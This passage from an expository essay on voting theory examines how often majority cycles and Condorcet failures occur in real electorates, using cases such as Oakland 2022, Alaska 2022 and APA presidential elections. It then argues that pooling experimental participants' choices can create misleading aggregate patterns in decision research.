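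Theorists also looked for restrictions on preferences that would make cycles impossible. The Scottish economist Duncan Black found the best-known one, which is that preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the candidates lie along a line, say from left to right. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line and, on either side of it, prefers candidates closer to that point. The voters can disagree about who is best, as long as they agree on the order of the candidates along the line.

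Suppose there are three candidates, L, M and R, with M in the middle. No voter with single-peaked preferences ranks M last, so anyone who prefers L to M has the ranking LMR and also prefers L to R. If a majority prefers L to M, that same majority therefore prefers L to R. This rules out a cycle in which L beats M, M beats R and R beats L. The same argument with L and R swapped rules out the reverse cycle.

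Amartya Sen's condition, value restriction, includes single-peakedness as a special case, as Gaertner notes in *Domain restrictions*. It requires that every set of three candidates include one whom no voter ranks last of the three, one whom no voter ranks in the middle, or one whom no voter ranks first. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB violate this condition because each candidate comes first once, second once and last once.

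Neither condition guarantees that different voting rules will produce the same result. The nine voters above have single-peaked preferences, with B between A and C, but plurality still reverses their majority order.

Conditions that must hold for every voter are also hard to meet in an electorate of millions, because a few eccentrics are enough to break either one. Regenwetter and colleagues examined national election surveys from three countries and found that, except in some very homogeneous groups, large numbers of respondents reported each ranking the survey allowed. They doubt that survey errors alone can explain this.

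So real electorates do not have the preferences that Black and Sen described. Their majorities can still be transitive, though this is no longer guaranteed, because both conditions are sufficient but neither is necessary. If a million people have single-peaked preferences and ten do not, the ten are very unlikely to create a cycle. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) recounts that the political scientist Richard Niemi ran simulations in 1969 and found that the larger the share of voters with single-peaked rankings, the more likely the group was to have a transitive ordering.

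### Letting opposite ballots cancel

A ballot of ABC and a ballot of CBA cancel out in every two-way vote. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Choosing subsets*, used this fact to replace Sen's condition with a much weaker one. The net preference for a ranking is the share of voters who hold it minus the share who hold its exact reverse. Here is an example with 100 voters:

| Ranking | Voters | Reverse ranking | Voters | Net preference for the first ranking |
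|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 25 | CBA | 15 | +10 |
| BAC | 20 | CAB | 10 | +10 |
| ACB | 18 | BCA | 12 | +6 |

Every ranking has at least ten supporters, so value restriction fails. But once ballots with opposite rankings cancel, only ABC, BAC and ACB have a surplus, and none of them puts A last. The ballots therefore satisfy net value restriction, which is Sen's condition applied to the surpluses. A beats B by 53 to 47, B beats C by 57 to 43 and A beats C by 63 to 37, so the majorities are transitive.

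With three candidates there are three pairs of opposite rankings, so there are eight possible combinations of surpluses if no pair is tied. Six of the eight satisfy net value restriction. Only two can produce a majority cycle, the one in which ABC, BCA and CAB all have a surplus and the one in which their reverses do.

Even these need not produce a cycle. Suppose the surpluses are 10 for ABC, 4 for BCA and 3 for CAB. Then A beats C by 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 votes, and the majority order is ABC. ABC has what Regenwetter and Grofman call a net preference majority, because its surplus is bigger than the other two combined. With surpluses of 10, 6 and 5, C would beat A by one vote and complete a cycle.

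Regenwetter and Grofman proved that if voters have strict rankings, strict majority preferences are transitive exactly when every set of three candidates satisfies net value restriction or has a ranking with a net preference majority. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, extended the analysis to voters who are indifferent between candidates or whose preferences are not rankings. Neither condition is necessary then. Net value restriction still guarantees that strict majority preferences are transitive, but majority preferences may be intransitive once ties are included. A net preference majority guarantees transitivity only if the preference that has it is a ranking, possibly with ties. Regenwetter and colleagues applied their results to the American National Election Studies of 1968, 1980, 1992 and 1996, and found transitive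 majorities in all four surveys even though Sen's condition failed in each.

For strict rankings, the two net conditions together amount to transitivity, so they cannot explain why real electorates should be transitive. But they show that an electorate can contain every kind of opinion and still have no cycle.

### A tie on a knife-edge

In an impartial culture all the net preferences are zero, so every two-way contest is an exact tie in the underlying population. But an odd number of voters with strict rankings cannot tie, so chance alone decides which side gets the majority. Adding voters doesn't change this, because the population has no majority preference for them to reveal.

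An electorate can be treated as a random sample because chance affects who turns out, how people fill in their ballots and how officials count them. The population is the underlying distribution of preferences.

Now tilt the population very slightly, by moving one voter in a hundred from CBA to ABC. A then leads B, B leads C, and A leads C, all by 51% to 49%. In a random sample of n voters, the expected lead in each contest is 0.02 × n votes, while the typical size of chance fluctuations in the lead is only about √n. The normal approximation gives these results:

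| Voters | Expected lead | Typical fluctuation | Chance that a given contest goes the right way | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 10 | 58% | 8.7% |
| 1,001 | 20 | 32 | 74% | 8.4% |
| 10,001 | 200 | 100 | 98% | 1.8% |
| 100,001 | 2,000 | 316 | over 99.9999% | under 1 in a billion |

Without the tilt, the chance of a cycle would stay just under 8.8% however many people voted. A tilt of this size barely lowers that chance in a committee of 101, but it nearly eliminates cycles in a city of 100,000 voters. Wider margins have the same effect with far fewer voters. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, calculate that if every margin is at least ten percentage points, 951 voters are enough to avoid a cycle among three candidates at least 99.7% of the time.

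The same thing happens in the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more it differs from a reference ranking. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues call the model's behaviour in large electorates trivial, because the chance that the favoured candidate is the Condorcet winner tends to 1. This reverses the old advice about turnout. Majority rule works better when more people vote, unless the population itself is tied or has a cycle.

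Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman tried this with preferences from real surveys in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (2002). They treated each survey as a population and drew 10,000 random samples of each size. Respondents to the 1996 American survey collectively preferred Bill Clinton to Bob Dole and Dole to Ross Perot. Less than 1% of the samples of 20 people had a cycle, but only 58% matched the whole order. With 101 people, 92% matched it, and with 500, practically all did.

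The majority winner in a 1976 German survey was much harder to reproduce from samples. Even samples of 2,000 people picked the right winner among three parties only about 81% of the time, as one would expect from a 51–49 contest between the top two. The samples had essentially no cycles. When a contest is close, the main danger is that the wrong candidate wins, and Tsetlin and Regenwetter (2003), in *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations*, suggest that such mistakes may harm society far more than cycles do.

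### The worst case and its exceptions

The theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues makes the impartial culture a worst case. It applies under these conditions:

- There are three candidates.
- Each voter is an independent random draw from a population of people who rank the candidates, possibly with ties.
- The population's weak majority preference is transitive. That is, if at least as many people prefer X to Y as prefer Y to X, and the same is true of Y and Z, then it is also true of X and Z.
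- The number of voters tends to infinity.

Under these conditions, the chance of a cycle tends to zero unless all three contests are tied in the population. If they are, the chance is greatest in the impartial culture with strict rankings, at 8.8%. Adding people who are indifferent between all three candidates doesn't change this chance, unless they are the whole population. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the impartial culture is also the worst case for more than three candidates, but did not find a proof.

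The result weakens an earlier explanation of why cycles are rare. In 1995 the political scientist Bradford Jones and his colleagues let voters be indifferent between candidates, which they considered more realistic. The chance of a cycle with 1,000,001 voters fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. But any departure from the impartial culture, realistic or not, lowers the chance of a cycle in large electorates unless it builds one in. The drop is therefore no evidence that indifference prevents cycles in real elections.

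The theorem doesn't guarantee that cycles are unlikely in an electorate of a fixed size. Suppose 51% of the population ranks ABC, 24.5% ranks BCA and 24.5% ranks CAB. The majority order is ABC, and A beats B and B beats C by 75.5% to 24.5%. But A beats C by only 51% to 49%, and if chance reverses that one result, there is a cycle. In the table above, this happens about 26% of the time with 1,001 voters, three times as often as in an impartial culture, and about 2% of the time with 10,001. Tsetlin and colleagues show that for any given number of voters, making A's lead over C small enough brings the chance of a cycle close to one half.

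The assumption of independent draws matters too. If large blocs of voters copy the same few leaders, a million ballots may contain no more independent information than a few hundred.

Large samples also do not make voting rules agree. Regenwetter and colleagues proved that as a sample grows, its order under plurality, the Borda count or any similar points system also converges to the population's order under that rule, provided that the population's order has no ties. If the rules disagree in the population, they will therefore disagree in large electorates drawn from it. If a population were divided in the same proportions as the nine voters above, nearly every large electorate would have a plurality winner who loses to both rivals head to head.

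If the population has a cycle, a large sample will probably have one too. Suppose an impartial culture is changed by adding one percentage point each to ABC, BCA and CAB and taking it from their reverses. Then A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, all by 51% to 49%. A sample of 10,001 voters has a cycle more than 93% of the time, and the chance tends to 1 as the sample grows. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, points out that both this kind of tilt and the harmless kind exist arbitrarily close to the impartial culture. He thinks the harmless kind is more plausible, partly because its conditions are less demanding and partly because observers have found so few cycles, but he treats which kind is more common as an empirical question.

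## How coherent are real elections?

Researchers need data on how voters rank the candidates to find out whether real populations contain cycles and whether rival voting rules would pick the same winner. Such data is scarce because most elections let voters mark only one name. Researchers have had to rely on surveys and on the few organisations and governments that use ranked ballots.

### Psychologists electing a president

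The American Psychological Association (APA) elects its president by instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. Members may rank as many of the five candidates as they like. If nobody has more than half of the first-place votes, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority of the remaining ballots. PrefLib's *APA Election Data* (2017), part of an online library of preference data, contains between 13,318 and 20,239 ballots for each year from 1998 to 2009.

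Many members rank only some of the candidates, so the results depend on how blanks are interpreted. Regenwetter and colleagues tried two readings in their status report. On the blanks-last reading, a voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one and is indifferent among the unranked. The ranked-only reading, which the mathematician William Zwicker suggested, counts only comparisons between ranked candidates. If a member ranks only candidate 3 first and candidate 2 second, blanks-last counts a vote for 3 over 2 and for both over 1, 4 and 5, whereas ranked-only counts just the vote for 3 over 2.

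They used a bootstrap to see whether small accidents of turnout or counting could have changed the results. For each election and each reading, they drew 10,000 random samples from the actual ballots, each as large as the original set, with some ballots appearing more than once and others not at all. They worked out the majority, Borda and plurality results in every sample.

In all eight elections from 1998 to 2005, and on both readings, practically none of the samples had a majority cycle. The table shows how often the Condorcet, Borda and plurality winners were the same person.

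| Election | Ballots | Same winner, blanks-last | Same winner, ranked-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 18,723 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1999 | 17,469 | 79% | 84% |
| 2000 | 20,239 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2001 | 17,911 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2002 | 17,094 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2003 | 17,956 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2004 | 16,245 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2005 | 14,506 | 2% | 63% |

For comparison, the three rules agreed 46% of the time in simulated impartial cultures with ties. When every possible partial ballot was equally likely, they agreed 38% of the time under the blanks-last reading and 34% under the ranked-only reading.

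In 1999, all three rules most often chose candidate 4, but 4's lead over 3 in first places was small enough for resampling to reverse it fairly often. The rules did disagree in 2005 on the blanks-last reading, where candidate 1 had the most first places but candidate 2 beat everyone head-to-head and won the Borda count. On the ranked-only reading, candidate 2 was again the Condorcet winner and usually the plurality winner too. This may be because a ballot with only one name provides no comparisons on the ranked-only reading, so it can't help the candidate it names. If candidate 1 had many supporters who ranked no one else, that reading would have removed much of 1's lead.

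A bootstrap figure of over 99% in the table means that one particular election was not close. It does not mean that voting rules agree in 99% of elections. The table provides eight observations about how often the rules agree in general, and seven of them are favourable.

The agreement is also mostly about winners. On the blanks-last reading, the most common majority order and the most common Borda order were identical from first to last in seven of the eight elections. The plurality order matched the majority order in only two, which makes sense because plurality ignores everything on a ballot below first place.

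Popov and colleagues extended the analysis to twelve elections and seven rules. The four added rules were the APA's own instant runoff, a runoff between the top two candidates, antiplurality (which elects the candidate with the fewest last-place rankings) and the Coombs rule (which repeatedly drops the candidate with the most last-place rankings). The rules again agreed very closely, especially on the best and worst candidates, and still did so in fairly small samples of the ballots.

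The agreement between voting rules is more surprising than the lack of cycles, because having many voters makes chance cycles unlikely but does not make the rules agree. The agreement must therefore come from the members' preferences. Popova (2012), in *The robust beauty of APA presidential elections*, left open why this happens and whether other electorates are similar.

### National electorates

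APA members are an unusual electorate, since they belong to one profession and are choosing a colleague. National surveys cover a much wider range of people, though researchers have to reconstruct the rankings from what respondents say about each party or candidate.

In their 2006 book, Regenwetter and his collaborators reconstructed voters' preferences in the United States, Germany and France and found virtually no evidence of cycles. They say that the assumptions used in the reconstruction often affected the estimated distribution of rankings but not the finding about cycles.

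The largest study of this kind, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The average survey had about 1,730 respondents, who rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella treated a higher rating as a preference and equal ratings as indifference, and ranked unrated parties last.

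All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, and so did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru's in 2011, though about 74% of the bootstrap samples for that election had no cycle. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the Peruvian respondents to correct for groups the survey had under-represented, the cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of samples.

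Barbaro and Kurella also looked for cycles below the Condorcet winner. They checked every set of three parties or candidates in each election, roughly 8,000 in all, and found five cycles.

They list two national elections in which earlier researchers found a likely cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American election of 2016. Their own data could not test the American case, because the surveys asked about only two candidates in most American presidential races. They also cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis. Every election in that study had at least one party that no other party beat, but usually no party strictly beat all the others. Whether nearly every electorate has a Condorcet winner may therefore depend on how one counts narrow or tied contests.

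The rival rules agreed less well in these surveys than in the APA, although the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases, close to the APA result. The Condorcet winner came first in the actual election in only 79% of presidential elections and 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation. The centrist Dutch party D66 was the Condorcet winner in 2010 but came sixth, with 7% of the vote. In Switzerland in 2011, the party with the most votes would have lost to every other party head-to-head.

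These figures compare survey ratings with real votes, and people do not always vote for the party they like best. Proportional representation also isn't meant to pick a single winner. Still, cycles seem to be absent in whole countries as well as in the APA, though the agreement between plurality and the other rules seems to carry over only in part. A party can be many people's second choice and hardly anyone's first, and plurality counts only first choices.

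### Counting ranked ballots

Public elections with ranked ballots avoid the need to infer rankings from ratings, and there are now enough of them to count. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, collected nearly 2,000:

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 |

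The American figure includes 28 APA elections. In all, 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. The American elections had five candidates on average, and about a quarter of large electorates would have no Condorcet winner under an impartial culture with five candidates.

Such counts can make electorates look more coherent than they are, because a candidate with more than half of the first-place votes is automatically the Condorcet winner, however voters rank the other candidates. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, looked only at elections in which nobody had a first-place majority. Of these 182 elections, all but one had a Condorcet winner, though in two of them the Condorcet winner lost.

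The one exception in that set was a city council race in Minneapolis in 2021. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the results of the three head-to-head contests that formed the cycle. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, though, so the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five.

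### A cycle in Oakland

In November 2022, voters in one district of Oakland, California, chose a school director from three candidates, Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, calls it the first documented American election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank everyone. These are the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

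| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | Manigo | 3,563 |
| Hutchinson | Resnick | 2,337 |
| Hutchinson | none | 2,327 |
| Manigo | Hutchinson | 4,194 |
| Manigo | Resnick | 2,150 |
| Manigo | none | 1,846 |
| Resnick | Hutchinson | 3,095 |
| Resnick | Manigo | 3,180 |
| Resnick | none | 3,740 |

Manigo's total against Hutchinson includes the voters who ranked Manigo first and those who ranked Resnick first and Manigo second, which makes 4,194 + 2,150 + 1,846 + 3,180 = 11,370. Hutchinson's total, calculated the same way, is 11,322, so Manigo won by 48 votes. Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, which completes the cycle.

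The voting rules also produced different winners. Resnick had the most first places and would have won under plurality. Manigo had the fewest, so the instant runoff eliminated her first, and Hutchinson won. Under Borda, Hutchinson wins if unranked candidates get as many points as the next available place would earn, but Resnick wins if they get none. Officials had initially declared Resnick the winner because of a wrong software setting, and he had already taken office when they found the mistake. Hutchinson replaced him in March 2023.

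This was a very close election. If 25 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had ranked those two the other way round, Hutchinson would have beaten both rivals. Also, 30% of the ballots named only one candidate. The 3,740 voters who ranked only Resnick expressed no preference between Manigo and Hutchinson, and if they had split even 51–49 in Hutchinson's favour, there would have been no cycle.

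The meaning of a blank matters even more here than it did in the APA. McCune's figures use the blanks-last reading, but his full table of ballots also allows the ranked-only one:

| Contest | Blanks-last | Ranked-only |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and Resnick | Hutchinson, 12,421 to 12,165 | Resnick, 6,762 to 6,354 |
| Resnick and Manigo | Resnick, 12,352 to 11,753 | Resnick, 7,158 to 6,167 |
| Manigo and Hutchinson | Manigo, 11,370 to 11,322 | Manigo, 7,861 to 7,541 |

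If each pairwise comparison counts only the ballots that rank both candidates, Resnick beats both of the others and there is no cycle. Treating unranked candidates as last is more natural in a three-person race, since a voter who ranks Hutchinson and leaves Resnick off presumably prefers Hutchinson. Even so, the clearest American example of a cycle depends on an assumption about what voters meant by leaving a space blank.

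### When the Condorcet winner loses

In August 2022, Alaska held a special election to fill its only seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, the former governor. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, give the ballots:

| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
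|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | 23,747 |

Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also identifies Begich as the Condorcet winner from the election's vote records.

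The blanks are less of a worry than in Oakland. The 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. For Peltola to have been more popular than Begich, about 70% of them would have had to prefer her, a Democrat, to Begich, a Republican like Palin. Begich would still have led Palin even if every voter who ranked only Peltola had preferred Palin to him.

In Alaska, majorities preferred Begich to Peltola, Peltola to Palin, and Begich to Palin, so there was no cycle. But the voting rules disagreed about the winner. Plurality and the instant runoff pick Peltola, while Begich is the Condorcet winner and, however one scores the blanks, the Borda winner. Most voters who marked a second choice chose Begich, but an instant runoff counts a voter's second choice only after eliminating their first, and Begich was the candidate eliminated.

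The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, was similar, except that different voting rules produced three different winners. Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes, Bob Kiss won the instant runoff, and Andy Montroll was the Condorcet and Borda winner. Montroll would have beaten Kiss head-to-head by 4,067 to 3,477. Burlington's voters later repealed ranked-choice voting.

In Graham-Squire and McCune's larger set, instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of the 181 elections that had one. Alaska voted again in November 2022 with the same three main candidates, and this time Peltola was the Condorcet winner and won the election. Instant runoff does sometimes fail to elect the Condorcet winner, as in the textbook examples, but a voter would probably never see this happen in a few dozen of these elections.

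### Committees and legislatures

In an older review, from 2014, the political scientist Adrian van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, drawn from 47 studies published between 1955 and 2010. That rate, 9.4%, is more than ten times the rate in Todd and Volić's collection. Van Deemen considered the practical importance of the paradox unsettled.

Van Deemen's count combines committees and legislatures with mass electorates, and cycles arise much more easily in small groups. Researchers have reported cycles in the US House of Representatives in the 1930s, in the electoral college that used to choose Finland's president, and in the Dutch parliament. Many of the 47 studies covered only a few votes each, and people who study a single vote may well choose it because something odd happened. The 9.4% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often cycles occur in any particular kind of election.

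Online polls give some idea of what happens in small groups. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote, and only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner. The polls that did averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Some of the others must have had ties rather than cycles, since exact ties are common with so few voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) shows how much ties can matter. Only 37% of the rankings of cities in its collection had an outright Condorcet winner, but another 28% had an option that tied with at least one other and lost to none.

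Thousands of mayoral and council elections provide reassuring evidence, but Riker's worry about control of the agenda applies most to committees and legislatures. Researchers have found cases in which people deliberately created a cycle to gain an advantage. Mackie's reply that nobody has demonstrated a harmful cycle in a real legislature may still be right, but those elections do little to support it.

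### What the ballots leave out

Incomplete ballots are a problem well beyond Oakland. According to McCune and Wilson's *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), typically 35% of American ranked ballots name only one candidate. Some voters can't complete their ballots because their city limits how many candidates they can rank. In more than half of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast because so many ballots ranked neither finalist. The winner of one San Francisco race in 2010 finished with 24.3% of ballots cast.

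Blanks can hide a cycle or, as in Oakland, help create one. They also make it harder to say what the majority wanted, because a "majority" in these studies usually means most of the voters who expressed a preference between two candidates, which can be well under half of all voters.

Many elections also have only two or three candidates with a real chance. Hopeless candidates add little opportunity for a cycle at the top, because they lose to all the serious ones. The impartial culture assumes that no candidate is hopeless, so it predicts far too many cycles for these elections. Barbaro and Kurella partly address this problem by checking every set of three parties, including sets of minor parties, which are often close to one another in popularity.

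Parties, primaries and nomination rules remove most possible candidates before anyone fills in a ranked ballot. Alaska's primary, for example, cuts the field to four. The evidence therefore covers only voters' choices among the candidates who remain. A politician who never ran might have beaten the winner and lost to the runner-up, and no ballot could reveal such a cycle. How much this matters is debatable. It should worry anyone asking whether the people have a coherent will about everything they could choose, but it need not if the question is only whether existing elections produce a defensible winner.

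The electorates are not a random selection either. Forty-one of the 182 American elections come from New York City in 2021, and many of those were party primaries, whose voters have more in common than the whole population does. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats at once, and parties often ran more than one candidate. The national surveys best address this worry, since they cover 59 countries and still show almost no cycles. It is encouraging that the surveys and ballots agree, because the surveys have different weaknesses, such as small samples and reconstructed rankings.

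### Why majorities rarely cycle

Ideology is the most obvious possible reason that cyclical patterns are rare in the population, since single-peaked preferences on a line from left to right would rule out cycles.

Real voters' preferences are close enough to single-peaked to help produce a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position, and that centrist parties were less likely to come last. But in 49% of the elections, describing how people rated the parties took three dimensions, and in another 34% it took two. With more than one dimension, single-peakedness no longer guarantees a Condorcet winner.

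The Dutch election of 2017 shows how an imperfect pattern can still prevent cycles. D66 lay between GreenLeft on the left and the conservative VVD on the right. Of 938 survey respondents, 342 preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the reverse. The VVD led GreenLeft by 376 to 368, and D66 also beat GreenLeft. With two margins this small, one might expect a different sample to produce a cycle easily.

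But the simplest route to a cycle requires both narrow results to change together, with GreenLeft overtaking the VVD and the VVD overtaking D66. The only strict ranking that helps with both is GreenLeft, VVD, D66, in which a left-wing voter puts the conservatives ahead of the centrists, and only 50 respondents had it. Most other voters who would help to reverse one result would make the other harder to reverse. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences and fewer than 20% put D66 last, which was enough to make D66 a robust Condorcet winner without anything close to unanimity.

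Discussion may be one source of this structure. Regenwetter and colleagues cite work on deliberative polls by Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions on an issue, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and answers the same questions again. List and his co-authors measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along any one ordering of the options, before and after the discussions.

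The share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Participants seem to have moved towards agreement on what the disagreement was about, for example whether a set of energy policies runs from cheap to clean. Single-peakedness requires only this kind of agreement, and participants did not generally come to agree on which option was best.

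Deliberative polls are intensive and few voters ever attend one, so they cannot directly explain why ordinary electorates are coherent. However, their effect is smaller on prominent issues, perhaps because campaigns, newspapers and arguments at work have already taught most people which party stands to the left of which. If so, cycles should be more common on obscure or technical questions that have not been publicly debated, and less common in elections between well-known parties and candidates.

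## Are some individual violations produced by pooling people's choices?

Experimenters often report which gamble most participants chose in each pair, and then ask which theory best predicts these majority choices. In effect, they hold a majority vote on each pair, with the participants as voters. Majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter's preferences are transitive, so the majority choices in an experiment can form one even when every participant's preferences are transitive.

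Regenwetter and colleagues warn in their status report that the literature on individual choice may therefore contain aggregation artefacts, patterns in pooled choices that few or none of the individuals displayed. They list Tversky's paper on intransitivity and Kahneman and Tversky's on prospect theory among the studies that pool choices this way. They say it is too early to tell how much damage pooling has done.

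### Three people and a theory none of them follows

Their example uses three gambles, each of which pays $74.75 on average:

| Gamble | Likely prize | Unlikely prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of $73 | 10% chance of $90.50 |
| B | 85% chance of $20 | 15% chance of $385 |
| C | 85% chance of $65 | 15% chance of $130 |

Suppose that most participants choose A over B, most choose B over C, and most choose C over A. A theory that gives each gamble a value cannot explain one person choosing like this, because values cannot run in a circle. This seems to rule out cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 refinement of prospect theory. For a gamble that pays y with probability p and otherwise a smaller prize x, the theory's formula is

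V = (1 − w(p)) × v(x) + w(p) × v(y),

where v(x) = x^α is the value of a prize and

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

is the weight on the better outcome. Both α and γ are above 0 and at most 1. A lower α means that extra money loses its appeal faster, and a lower γ bends the weights further away from the probabilities. If both are 1, V is just the average payout.

People can differ in α and γ. Here are the values for three people who all follow the theory:

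| Person | α | γ | Weight on a 10% chance | Weight on a 15% chance | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.151 | 0.155 | 69.37 | 69.00 | 68.83 | ABC |
| Felix | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.194 | 0.229 | 67.06 | 87.90 | 69.95 | BCA |
| Gita | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.175 | 0.220 | 8.71 | 7.80 | 8.80 | CAB |

For example, Gita values a prize at its square root and gives a 15% chance a weight of about 0.22, so B is worth 0.78 × √20 + 0.22 × √385, or about 7.8, to her. (Each person has their own scale, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

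Emma and Gita choose A over B, Emma and Felix choose B over C, and Felix and Gita choose C over A. Their pooled choices form a cycle, with a two-to-one majority at each step, although nobody's own choices are cyclical. The same three rankings produce the simplest majority cycle in an election.

A rival theory now seems to do better. The psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic in 2006 as a rule of thumb that people might use instead of weighing prizes by their chances. For gambles with two prizes, *Beyond the Surface* describes three steps:

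- If the smaller prizes differ by more than a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble whose smaller prize is higher.
- Otherwise, if the chances of getting the smaller prize differ by more than ten percentage points, take the gamble where that chance is lower.
- Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher top prize.

In the original version, the chooser also rounds the tenth to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50. Between A and B, the smaller prizes differ by $53, which is more than $50 (a tenth of $385, rounded), so the chooser picks A. Between B and C, the smaller prizes differ by only $45 and the chances are equal, so the chooser picks B for its $385 prize. Between C and A, neither the $8 difference nor the five-point difference in chances is big enough to decide the choice, so the chooser picks C for its $130 prize.

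The heuristic therefore predicts all three majority choices, while cumulative prospect theory can predict at most two. But all three people followed cumulative prospect theory, and none chose as the heuristic predicts. Brandstätter and his co-authors had argued for their heuristic partly by counting how many majority choices it predicted in published experiments, a method that would favour the wrong theory in this example.

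The example is contrived because it needs participants to split fairly evenly between rankings that form a cycle, and real electorates rarely do. But pooling may produce cycles more often in experiments than in elections, because researchers often choose gambles that are close in value, which brings participants' preferences closer to the even splits of an impartial culture.

### Typical choices and typical people

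If two-thirds of a group make each of three choices, a different third may refuse each time, in which case nobody makes all three. In general, the share of people who show every part of a pattern is at least the sum of the shares who show each part, minus 100% for each part after the first. For three choices at two-thirds each, this minimum is zero.

Long lists of typical tendencies are especially risky. If 75% of people avoid risk over gains, 75% seek it over losses, 75% are loss averse and 75% give too much weight to small chances, there may be nobody who does all four. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang's *Reply to Commentaries* compares claims that "people" have such combinations of traits to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a combination more likely than one of its parts. Its example is impossible, though, because it supposes that 60% of people have each of two properties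 and only 10% have both, when at least 20% must have both.

Muye Chen, Regenwetter and Clintin Davis-Stober make a broader claim in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*. People who all satisfy one theory may collectively behave as if they satisfied a competing theory, as Emma, Felix and Gita do. They may also collectively fit a version of their own theory with very different implications. For example, the three gamblers' median values of α and γ are 0.97 and 0.56, the same as Felix's. These values make B by far the best gamble, but Emma puts B second and Gita puts it last.

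Chen and her co-authors add that replication, large samples and high-quality data cannot detect or repair such artefacts. In a population made up of equal numbers of Emmas, Felixes and Gitas, an experiment with 1,000 participants would almost certainly find the cycle, and so would every careful replication. A larger sample only measures the pooled population more accurately, and the pooled population is the wrong thing to measure.

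Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, trace the problem to how researchers derive predictions about choices from theories about preferences. They criticize three common methods: counting how many choices, across all participants and problems, agree with the predicted pattern; comparing the pattern with the majority choice in each problem; and counting the problems in which two experimental conditions differ significantly in the predicted direction.

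The first of these counts can be high even when a theory is false of everybody. If a theory predicts ten choices and each participant makes nine of them, it gets 90% of choices right even though every participant violates it. Regenwetter and Robinson identify two fallacies behind such methods: composition, which is inferring something about the whole from its parts, and sweeping generalization, which is applying a general statement to cases it does not fit. Their main test case is research on whether people give too much or too little weight to small probabilities, including the finding that this seems to depend on whether people read the odds or learn them from experience.

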